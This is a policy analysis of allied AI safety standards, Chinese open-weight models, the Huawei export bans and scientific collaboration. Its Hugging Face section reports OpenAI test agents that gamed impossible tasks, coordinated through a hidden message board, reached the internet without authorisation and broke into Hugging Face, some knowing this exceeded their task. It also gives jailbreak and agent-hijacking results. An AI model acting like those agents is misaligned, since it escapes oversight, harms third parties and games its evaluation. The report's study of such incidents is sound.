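If eight of the ten developers follow the standard, the yearly risk falls by about four-fifths as much as it would if all ten did. The two outsiders then cause roughly 70 percent of the remaining risk. Each outsider's yearly risk would have to rise to about 4.5 percent to cancel the gain. On these numbers, allies would be right to start without the outsiders, but once the allies' developers follow the standard, the allies would gain most by bringing the outsiders in.

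The example favors a partial standard because it assumes that the outsiders start with the same risk as everyone else. If they start at 3 percent each, a standard that the other eight follow lowers the total risk from 13.2 to 6.7 percent, only a little over half of the possible reduction. If one of the outsiders has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident and the other nine developers have a 1 percent chance each, a standard for the other eight lowers the total from 54 to 51 percent and is barely worth the trouble. The weakest-link rule applies here because the total can never be lower than the highest individual risk.

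It also matters whether one failure can cause permanent harm. People can recover from most accidents, and for those the expected number per year is a better guide than the chance of at least one. The partial standard reduces that number from 0.1 to 0.028, or from one accident every ten years to one about every 36 years. If a single failure is irreversible, the ten-year column is more relevant. Eight careful developers and two careless ones still leave a one-in-four chance of disaster within a decade, and few governments would find that acceptable.

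Treating accidents at different developers as independent is another simplification. Developers use much of the same software and copy one another's methods, so a single flaw could cause several accidents in the same year. The standard may also change the risk outside the group. Developers there can copy published guidance, which would lower their risk. But Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules, and that would raise the risk outside the group.

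### How far behind the outsiders are

Chinese developers of open-weight models are the most important group that an allied standard would not cover. In mid-2026, most estimates put their models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The gap was smaller for the next Chinese model it assessed, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likens it to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking.

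The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that July's leading Chinese model was at least four months behind and probably six. These estimates depend on the choice of tests, and both sides have released stronger models since.

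A gap of this size gives the allied group a head start. If American companies put strict safeguards on a model that can find serious software flaws, defenders have perhaps half a year to find and repair those flaws with it before attackers can download an open-weight model with similar ability. The safeguards are still worth having, but governments need to treat them as temporary and use the time. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall every copy, which is why UK AISI describes the misuse risk from open models as "persistent and irreversible".

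Chinese open-weight models are also widely used outside China, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025). The paper says this could affect AI governance and safety, and it advises policymakers to look closely at how people use the models. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that American companies have begun to use them too. But adoption varies a lot from model to model. CAISI found that in the first month after its release, people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often as they had DeepSeek R1 over the same period, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss, OpenAI's American open-weight model.

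### What government tests found

In 2025, CAISI ran its first major test of Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

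The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack on real software and didn't state a harmful purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

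For Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the British and American institutes tested hacking ability together. One exercise simulated a company network that an attacker had to take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
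|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full takeover of the network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 (the two best) |
| Most severe type of software attack achieved, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the American models' full ability, the institutes had switched off some of their safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The simulated network had no active defenders, so one success in ten does not mean that Kimi K3 could take over a well-protected company.

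CAISI is not neutral, because its tasks include strengthening American leadership in AI. The US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominates "adversary AI". CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its online service, and compared it with American products that had their filters on. The comparison is still fair for deliberate misuse, because a criminal would run the model in the same way, but it is less informative about ordinary customers of Z.ai's own service.

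The bigger problem for a standard is that anyone with the right skills can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whether Chinese or American. CAISI accepts this and treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A Chinese signature on a standard about refusing harmful requests would therefore do little about this risk. To reduce it, the standard would have to specify which capabilities a developer must test for, and perhaps remove, before publishing the weights.

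Z.ai also shows that joining a norm does not guarantee strong safeguards. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its old name, Zhipu AI, and two years later released a model that helped with every attack in CAISI's ten software tasks. Signatories set their own limits, so Z.ai may not have considered this risk intolerable.

Developers outside an allied standard sometimes take precautions anyway. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the changes. The reduction is modest, and the model still scored higher than Kimi K3. But removing knowledge in training suits an open-weight model because it is harder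 to undo than a trained refusal. The Chinese government also proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malicious software. These steps would put Moonshot somewhere between 1 percent and 0.1 percent in the ten-developer example, even though no allied body had invited it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

American companies cause serious incidents too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code to prove the attack had worked. It had reduced the agents' safeguards to see what they could do, and intended them to work alone and without internet access.

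Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents given one looked for a way to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared server for software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided the work among themselves. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead.

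OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face's computers. An agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, during training. A team at OpenAI saw some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the server, and agents had a new board running by 8 July. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's computers by 11 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security system raised the alert that led the company to its own agents.

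The incident began and ended within the allied group, so a standard that included China would not have prevented it. Better isolation of test systems and a rule about reporting unauthorised communication between agents might have, and American companies could have adopted both on their own. The incident was also not a single lapse, as METR's May 2026 report on risks from agents inside AI companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information for the report.

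Outsiders cannot tell whether American developers are more dangerous than Chinese ones, because no Chinese company took part in the METR report and most publish little about their severe-risk testing. Even the American record is incomplete, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily, as Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, points out in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

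The case weakens the assumption in the ten-developer example that members of the group reach 0.1 percent. Suppose the standard is loose, or companies follow it carelessly, and the eight members only get down to 0.5 percent. With two outsiders at 1 percent, the total is 5.8 percent. Persuading the outsiders to join on the same terms would reduce it to 4.9 percent, while getting the eight members down to 0.1 percent without the outsiders joining would reduce it to 2.8 percent. For accident risk, then, allies with a weak standard should probably fix it before they spend much effort extending it.

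An outside developer's model also helped Hugging Face respond to the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The loose safeguards that CAISI criticised in its July assessment were useful to a defender that needed to act quickly. A good standard for hacking tasks would need a way for companies under attack to get access quickly, or they will keep a less restricted model available.

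OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If the gap is still around half a year when that happens, many people will be able to run such agents, and most will have no security team monitoring them.

### How a race lowers safety

The ten-developer example also leaves out how competition affects each developer's risk. A company that fears losing to a rival may cut its testing short. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

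In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

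Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

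se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams, or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with enmity and with the number of teams. With full enmity and μ = 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

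| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving enmity (e) reduces the danger wherever there is any. Excluding a country could therefore reduce safety even among the countries that remain. If exclusion makes the rivals more hostile, e rises for everyone, and the members of the group also have more reason to cut corners. Finding out whether exclusion has that effect requires evidence from outside the model.

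Knowing more about rivals usually reduces safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader can see exactly how much safety its lead allows. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. The smaller the lead, the fewer precautions it takes, and with a rival close behind it takes almost none. The exception is the last row of the table, where enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage. In that case, public information is safer than private information, although complete ignorance is still safest.

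The rules of Armstrong and colleagues' model suggest what would happen if only some teams followed a standard, a case they don't consider. Suppose one team commits to complete safety and the other takes no precautions. The careless team always wins when μ = 1, and wins seven times out of eight when μ = 2. The ten-developer example misses this problem because it treats the careless developers as only two among ten, when in a race they may finish first. The careful team can still win if it starts far enough ahead, so the American lead gives allied developers some room for precautions. They have less room as the lead shrinks, which is also why American officials care so much about whether Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones.

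The model is much simpler than the real industry. It has one race, one winner and one moment of danger, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and can learn from accidents. The teams in the model also cannot check one another's precautions or agree on verifiable limits. The results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts.

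### What to disclose

The race model gives a reason to limit transparency about capability, because that information makes teams more reckless. Nothing in the model suggests that learning about a rival's accidents or safeguards has the same effect. A company can publish a full account of how its agents escaped from a test system without revealing how close it is to its next major model.

The two kinds of information are harder to separate in evaluations. From CAISI's reports on Chinese models, the public learns which safeguards failed, and both countries learn how many months apart they are. In the race model, knowing the gap makes a narrow lead more dangerous. Complete secrecy is impossible anyway, because companies sell access to their models and rivals can test them on the day of release.

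Secrecy also has a drawback, as Armstrong and colleagues note, because it can interfere with building the trust that rivals need to agree on slowing down. A sensible compromise would be for developers to publish incidents and safeguards, and to give detailed results on unreleased models to a government institute that announces only whether a developer has crossed an agreed threshold. Allied countries could arrange this through their existing institutes. It would be harder between the United States and China, because the network that connects those institutes includes the United States but not China.

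## The ban on dealing with Huawei and its effect on standards bodies

Huawei, the telecoms company, is the best-documented case of what happens when a leading Chinese firm loses contact with the people it writes standards with. In May 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from most American technology. The decision was not about standards, but it created a legal risk for American engineers who worked on them with Huawei, one of the largest participants in their field. The US government changed the rules three times over the next five years and published its reasons each time.

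### The listing of May 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List from 16 May 2019. Anyone who wanted to send Huawei an item covered by the US export regulations then needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS based its decision mainly on an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran.

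Four days later, BIS issued a temporary licence for some dealings with Huawei, including work necessary to develop 5G standards in a "duly recognized" international body. Companies could not tell whether this meant other standards work with Huawei was now illegal. In August BIS withdrew the 5G permission, saying the existing rules were enough, and listed another 46 Huawei affiliates.

### Why a conversation can be an export

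The export regulations cover goods and technical information in any form, including speech. An American engineer who explains an unpublished design to a Huawei employee may therefore be exporting it, even if nothing is sold. Information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely is exempt. Standards bodies had generally relied on this exemption, since most of them publish their standards.

The exemption was narrower than many had hoped. In August 2019, BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019) listed activities that needed a licence if they involved Huawei and American information that was not public. These included closed working groups, emails between members, members-only websites, and drafts that nobody intended to publish.

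Suppose an engineer at an American chip company presents a new way to correct errors in a wireless signal to a closed working group that includes someone from Huawei. Another member asks how well the method works when the signal is weak, and the engineer has unpublished test results that would answer the question. The proposal may be exempt because it will appear in the final standard, but the test results may not be. A cautious company lawyer would tell the engineer not to answer, or not to attend.

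The restriction applied to what American companies told Huawei. Huawei could still present its own technology to everyone in the room.

### Suspensions and silence

After the ban, some standards consortia suspended Huawei's membership, while others limited it to non-technical activities, according to RCR Wireless' *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*. More than two dozen US-based groups, including the Ethernet Alliance and the HDMI Forum, asked the Commerce Department to exempt their work. They warned that excluding companies with large markets could lead to competing standards. ANSI, which represents the United States in ISO, argued that the ban did not cover open standards work.

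Baron and Kanevskaia report in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* that 3GPP and the IEEE both issued statements on the restrictions, then revoked or reversed those statements after their members objected. The IEEE had also briefly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers.

Many American companies did more than the law required, because breaking export law risks heavy penalties and a company usually gains little from any one meeting. Some believed they had to leave the bodies they most wanted to influence, according to *Department of Commerce Gives Industry What it asked for*, a 2022 post by an adviser who had helped the industry file its complaints. *Huawei Trade Ban Killed America's Voice in Global Standard Setting Organizations*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF a year into the ban, argued that the restriction on sharing proposals hurt only American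 firms, not Huawei.

Most of this evidence is testimony from people who wanted looser rules, so it may exaggerate the damage. But BIS, which had imposed the restrictions, reached much the same conclusion.

### Three rules that reopened participation

BIS issued rules loosening the restrictions in June 2020, September 2022 and July 2024. All three apply mainly to low-level technology, meaning items that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons or leaves off its main control list.

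| Rule | What companies could share without a licence | With whom | For what work | BIS's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Low-level technology | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Developing or revising a standard in a body that met a US government definition | US companies had to be able to work in bodies where Huawei was active |
| September 2022 | Also low-level software and some encryption | Most organisations on the Entity List | Most work on a voluntary standard intended for publication | Uncertainty had led US companies to limit their participation |
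| July 2024 | No change | Also organisations under other restrictions on particular users | Also mandatory standards, and clearly also work on standards already published | Losing US leadership in standards was a greater security threat than sharing the technology |

The first rule, BIS's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), cancelled the advisory opinion of August 2019 but covered only Huawei and its affiliates. SIA (2020), the American chip industry's association, pointed out that FiberHome, another Chinese company on the Entity List, was also a member of 3GPP. An American engineer could now explain a design to Huawei without a licence but might need one if someone from FiberHome was in the room. Three makers of surveillance and AI technology on the list, SenseTime, Hikvision and Dahua, belonged to MPEG, the group that writes video standards. The problem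 was already close to AI standards, because MPEG came under the same parent committee as SC 42, which writes them.

SIA also objected that the rule might not cover work done after a standard is finished, because its text mentioned only developing or revising a standard. For example, the makers of a Wi-Fi thermostat and a router may have to exchange unpublished details to check that their products work together.

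BIS received 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule, 18 of them from associations and other industry organisations. All were broadly supportive, but most commenters wrote that companies were still uncertain. BIS therefore extended the exemption beyond Huawei in *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), and asked whether the new scope was adequate for other fields, including AI.

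The American telecoms industry association, TIA (2023), was satisfied with the second rule. Others were not, partly because BIS had by then listed more than 400 organisations under provisions the exemption did not cover. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it away from any meeting a listed company might attend.

BIS's 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, dealt with this by removing low-level technology from the scope of the export regulations when companies release it for standards work. BIS wrote that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in standards bodies, and that some of these bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. It concluded that the threat from giving up American participation and leadership "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology.

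Some comments on the earlier rule directly concerned safety. One warned that large listed companies that were shut out might develop competing standards and keep the security flaws they found to themselves. BIS cited no case in which this had happened. BIS itself gave the example of civil aviation, where American and Russian authorities both take part in ICAO despite US export controls on Russia.

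Officials under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden accepted that the restriction was hurting American participation. Governments seldom say this about their own security measures, which makes the conclusion more credible. However, BIS was measuring the harm to American leadership and did not try to find out whether the resulting standards were worse or anyone was less safe.

### Who gained influence in 3GPP

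Chen's *Who steps into the void?* uses 3GPP's own records to study which third-party companies became more influential after the sanctions, when Huawei and American companies could no longer cooperate normally. It tracks the proposals of 67 active third-party companies, those neither American nor part of Huawei, across 535 meetings.

Two kinds of company did. One kind had technology that could replace what Huawei or the American companies had contributed, which Chen calls the substitution effect. For example, American firms that can no longer work with Huawei would have a reason to work with an equipment maker whose radio technology resembles Huawei's. The effect was stronger when the companies already knew each other.

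Other companies gained because they had links to both sides and could pass information between them. Chen calls this the brokerage effect. The effect was weaker when Huawei and the American companies worked on similar technology, perhaps because they could understand each other's proposals without much help.

In the doctoral dissertation *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem*, Chen (2023) also compared American companies directly with Huawei and found that the sanctions had reduced their influence relative to Huawei's. This fits 3GPP's reliance on consensus, which is hard to reach without discussing the details with one of the biggest delegations. Chen also describes "huddling", in which companies respond to political risk by cooperating more with partners from their own country.

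This research is more convincing than the industry's complaints because it is based on what companies did in the meetings. But the pandemic moved 3GPP's meetings online less than a year after the listing, and that may also have changed who had influence. Companies also settle a lot in private before anyone submits a proposal, so the records show who gained more reliably than they show how much.

### Huawei's position in 5G and 6G

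Huawei remained active in standards work. Baron and Kanevskaia examined attendance at 3GPP, the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols. In the latest years of their data, which run to about 2020, Huawei sent more people to each of the three than any other organisation, making it the first company to lead attendance at all three.

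In the same data, most participants still came from Western countries, and Chinese participants held a smaller share of working-group chairs than of attendance, so the data do not show a Chinese takeover. Huawei employees held more chairs than their attendance alone would suggest, but so did employees of other large companies. Baron and Kanevskaia expected Huawei's role to grow because it had hired many people with experience in standards bodies, and experience is the best predictor of who becomes a chair.

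Attendance is a rough measure of influence, because a company can send many engineers and still lose the argument. Another indication is ownership of standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to follow the standard. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* reported in 2022 that Huawei held more of these patents for 5G than any other company. Chinese firms together held about a third. Much of that position predates the listing, so it is evidence that the ban did not push Huawei out of 5G, but not that the ban helped it.

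China has also stayed with the common system for 6G. In November 2026 a conference in Shanghai issued a declaration supporting a single global 6G standard, written within 3GPP and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. China's 6G promotion group has about 170 Chinese and foreign companies as members (樊 and 张, *财经聚焦｜标准研制加速冲刺，6G还有多远*, 2026). The first version of the standard is due in the first half of 2029 (Global Times, *6G declaration in Shanghai calls for unified global standards*, 2026). Huawei is still promoting its own ideas, and in October it set out a design for a 6G core network built around AI agents (EconoTimes, *Huawei Outlines AI-Native Core as 3GPP 6G Report Remains Draft*, 2026).

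These are Chinese state media reports of a Chinese event, and it is easy to express support for open standards. But the position also suits China, because its companies earn more from patents in a worldwide standard than in a domestic one. In mobile networks, the ban weakened American participation for some years but did not split the standard.

### The server test that split

A less well-known standard did split. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry non-profit with about 140 member companies, maintains SERT, a piece of software that measures how efficiently a server uses electricity. The United States, the EU and Japan all use it in their energy rules. ITIF's *The U.S.-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2023) describes what happened to it:

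1. Before the listing, Huawei and more than a dozen other Chinese companies belonged to SPEC. China's national standardisation institute was preparing to adopt SERT, and a draft Chinese standard named it as the only test.
2. After the United States listed Huawei and other Chinese companies, SPEC ended their membership for fear of breaking the law.
3. The excluded companies helped the Chinese institute develop a rival test, BenchSee. Huawei argued that it was unfair to make it use an American tool that it could neither access nor help to govern.
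4. China made BenchSee mandatory. Huawei and the Chinese government then asked the EU's telecoms standards institute to accept it alongside SERT.
5. In 2023 the Commerce Department confirmed that SERT counted as a standard, so the Chinese companies could return to SPEC. By August of that year, neither Huawei nor the others had rejoined.

Energy efficiency was not a security concern, and a clear exemption in 2019 would probably have prevented the break. ITIF considers BenchSee less demanding than SERT and much less open, because the Chinese government controls the test and outsiders cannot see how it makes decisions about it. Manufacturers that sell in both markets now face two tests.

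The exclusion may not have been the only cause. China had earlier tried to write its own test and given up because it was difficult, and it has long set its own national standards, such as WAPI for wireless networks. The sanctions gave China a good argument for the independence it already wanted, and some capable companies to pursue it. ITIF also criticizes both the sanctions policy and Chinese standards practice, so its account of each side's motives deserves some caution.

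### Whether the wider restrictions were worth it

Supporters of the Huawei restrictions can accept all of this and still think the policy was right. Mobile networks are critical infrastructure, and a government that distrusts a supplier has good reasons to limit that supplier's growth. WiredGov's *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions* (2025) also notes that sanctions delayed Huawei's 5G phone chip by years, and argues that the main supplier countries should impose controls together to make them more effective. If advanced chips have military uses, a delay of several years may matter more than some lost influence over technical specifications.

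Critics reply that the delay was temporary. In *Backfire*, another ITIF report, Balbontin (2025) argues that Huawei is now more innovative than before the controls and that the controls also hurt American suppliers. Huawei's revenue grew by 3.1 percent in the first half of 2023, but its income was still below its pre-sanctions level (ECIPE's *How Huawei Weathered the Storm*). Both sides agree that the controls hurt Huawei and that it has recovered considerably. They disagree about how much the delay was worth, and the evidence on standards cannot settle that.

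The United States could have had the security gains without most of the damage to standards work. The 2024 rule left the licence requirement for commercial dealings with Huawei in place, and governments can keep Huawei's equipment out of their networks without forbidding their engineers to talk to the company. The harm came mainly from a broad rule and five years of uncertainty about what it covered.

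Some supporters of a tougher policy would object that Huawei's presence in standards bodies is itself the danger. Hudson Institute's *The Multitier Battle Against Chinese 5G Dominance* recommends using export controls and standards policy to limit China's advance in 5G and 6G. Reports that Chinese participants manipulate the process give this view some support, but Carnegie Endowment (2021) described the extent of such behaviour as largely unknown. Evidence also suggests that Chinese companies do not get their way easily. A study of 3GPP cited in ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) found that proposals from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to succeed than those from established Western companies.

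### How far the case applies to AI

Export law unintentionally reduced American companies' influence in 3GPP, because Huawei remained a member and they could not speak freely in front of it. An allied group for AI safety would deliberately exclude Chinese companies, so the Americans could talk to everyone present. The Huawei case is therefore poor evidence against such a group. It is better evidence against a body that includes both American and Chinese experts but leaves the Americans unsure what they are allowed to say.

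Another difference is that companies can earn patent fees from telecoms standards. Apple, for example, pays Qualcomm $7.50 per iPhone for its patents on parts of the 5G specifications, according to Myeongwan Kim, an economist quoted in the University of Toronto's *Understanding China's 5G standardization*. Companies therefore fight hard to get their technology into a telecoms standard and have a strong reason to stay in the body that writes it. Phones also have to work with networks in other countries, which makes a separate standard expensive.

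AI safety standards mostly lack both features. Few companies would earn patent income from a method of testing models, and a chatbot tested by a Chinese method works just as well in Europe. That leaves less to fight over, which should make agreement easier. But an excluded company also has less reason to come back, so the survival of a single mobile standard is only weak evidence that AI safety standards would stay unified.

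The server test, SERT, is a closer comparison to AI evaluations because it also produces a score that regulators can use. China had been ready to adopt the foreign version. Four years after the exclusion, China had its own mandatory test and its companies had not returned. A single case cannot show how often this would happen, but it suggests that standards for tests split more easily than standards for networks.

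The legal problem already affects AI developers. In January 2025 BIS added Z.ai to the Entity List, less than a year after the company signed the Seoul commitments. Under the 2024 rule, American engineers can share low-level technology with Z.ai for a standard that is intended for publication. The exemption does not cover other standards, which may include some of the most important for safety, such as tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. An American company would need legal advice before discussing the unpublished details of such a test with Z.ai, much as chip companies did with Huawei in 2019.

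## What exclusion does to scientific collaboration

Governments are more likely to accept a safety test if their own scientists have run it, criticised it and got the same result, as the three institutes in the 2024 pilot tried to do. Peer review adds criticism from outsiders. Eight experts reviewed DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model before *Nature* published it in September 2025. According to the journal's news report, the company responded by adding details about its training data and the model's safety. No allied government could have demanded that safety information from a Chinese developer.

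Evaluators learn a lot from colleagues that papers leave out, such as how much effort to put into prompting a model or which surprising results usually turn out to be software faults. Scientists who have never worked together or met at a conference share less of this knowledge and have less reason to trust a result they cannot check themselves.

### The IEEE reviewer ban of 2019

The IEEE publishes many of the leading journals in electronics and computing. In late May 2019, about two weeks after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE barred Huawei employees from editing or reviewing papers. It was probably worried that the exemption for public information might not cover papers under review, since they had not yet been published.

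TechNode reported that the China Computer Federation, a professional association in Beijing, suspended ties with the IEEE and said it would drop some IEEE journals from its list of recommended publications. Chinese universities use that list when they hire and promote computer scientists, so the threat was serious. Sixth Tone's *IEEE Walks Back Restrictions on Huawei-Affiliated Scientists* (2019) reports that Zhang Haixia of Peking University vowed to resign as editor of an IEEE journal. On 2 June, ten Chinese societies, including the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, issued a joint letter urging the IEEE to correct its mistake.

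The IEEE lifted the ban that same day, US time. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) told members that the association had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from heavy penalties while it asked the US government what the rules covered. The government replied that export controls did not apply to the IEEE's publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019).

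The ban lasted only days and probably affected few papers. The IEEE imposed it out of its own caution, and a call to the Commerce Department before the announcement might have prevented it. The IEEE already had some experience with such restrictions. In 2004 the US Treasury had dropped a requirement that journals get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, which let IEEE journals keep handling work from Iran and Cuba.

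### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

A similar mistake did more lasting damage seven years later. NeurIPS, a leading annual conference on machine learning, belongs to a foundation in California and has to follow US sanctions law. Its 2026 handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many more organisations than the foundation has to exclude.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | NeurIPS publishes the handbook, which appears to bar papers from companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. |
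| 25 March | The CCF calls on Chinese researchers to stop submitting and reviewing papers. |
| 26 March | The Chinese Association of Automation also calls for a boycott. |
| 27 March | The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, stops funding travel to the conference and will no longer count its 2026 papers as research achievements. |
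| 27 March | NeurIPS apologises and replaces the link. |

These dates come from a state media report, Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). In its statement, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), NeurIPS blames a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and denies intending to go beyond the law. The foundation still cannot accept work from organisations on the narrower sanctions list.

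CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a Chinese scientist, a former area chair at the conference, who said many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. This testimony is anonymous and dates from April. Some Chinese researchers stayed involved, and the organising committee for the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

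China's stronger position may explain why the second dispute was harder to end. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. A country that contributes so many of a conference's papers has the leverage to threaten it. Chinese scientists also learned from both disputes that an American organisation could suddenly shut them out because of a legal misunderstanding, and that risk remains even if the organisation corrects its mistake a few days later.

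### What happened to listed companies' research

The best evidence on how exclusion affects innovation comes from patents. In the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 Chinese firms on the Entity List in a global patent database. They compared firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted Chinese firms in the same sectors with similar patent histories, and measured how their patenting diverged after the listing.

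Suppose two matched firms each filed 100 patents a year. After one was listed, it filed 110 and the other filed 122. The estimated effect of the listing would be a loss of about 10 percent, even though the listed firm was filing more than before. The actual estimate was a loss of 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality by giving more weight to patents that later patents often cite.

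| Group | Patenting after the listing |
|---|---|
| Listed Chinese firms that had worked with US inventors | Fell, and accounted for the whole decline |
| Listed Chinese firms that had not | No decline, and by some measures a rise |
| Unlisted Chinese firms in the same technology fields | Fell slightly less than at listed firms |
| Chinese firms in fields that build on the affected technology | Fell |
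| Chinese firms in fields that the affected technology builds on | Rose |
| US firms in the same fields | No significant change overall, but a fall among those that had worked with Chinese inventors |

Listed firms' patents also named fewer American inventors and somewhat fewer Europeans, but more inventors from advanced Asian economies such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore. This suggests that when one country imposes a restriction, some collaboration moves elsewhere unless that country's allies impose the same restriction.

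The pattern fits the idea that Chinese firms lost useful colleagues but does not prove it. Firms with American co-inventors may also have relied more on American chips and software, which the listing cut off at the same time. Some firms may have kept more inventions secret. The patent data stop in 2021, and Cao and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as China's own research improves. The firms with the strongest patent records in their industries already lost less than others.

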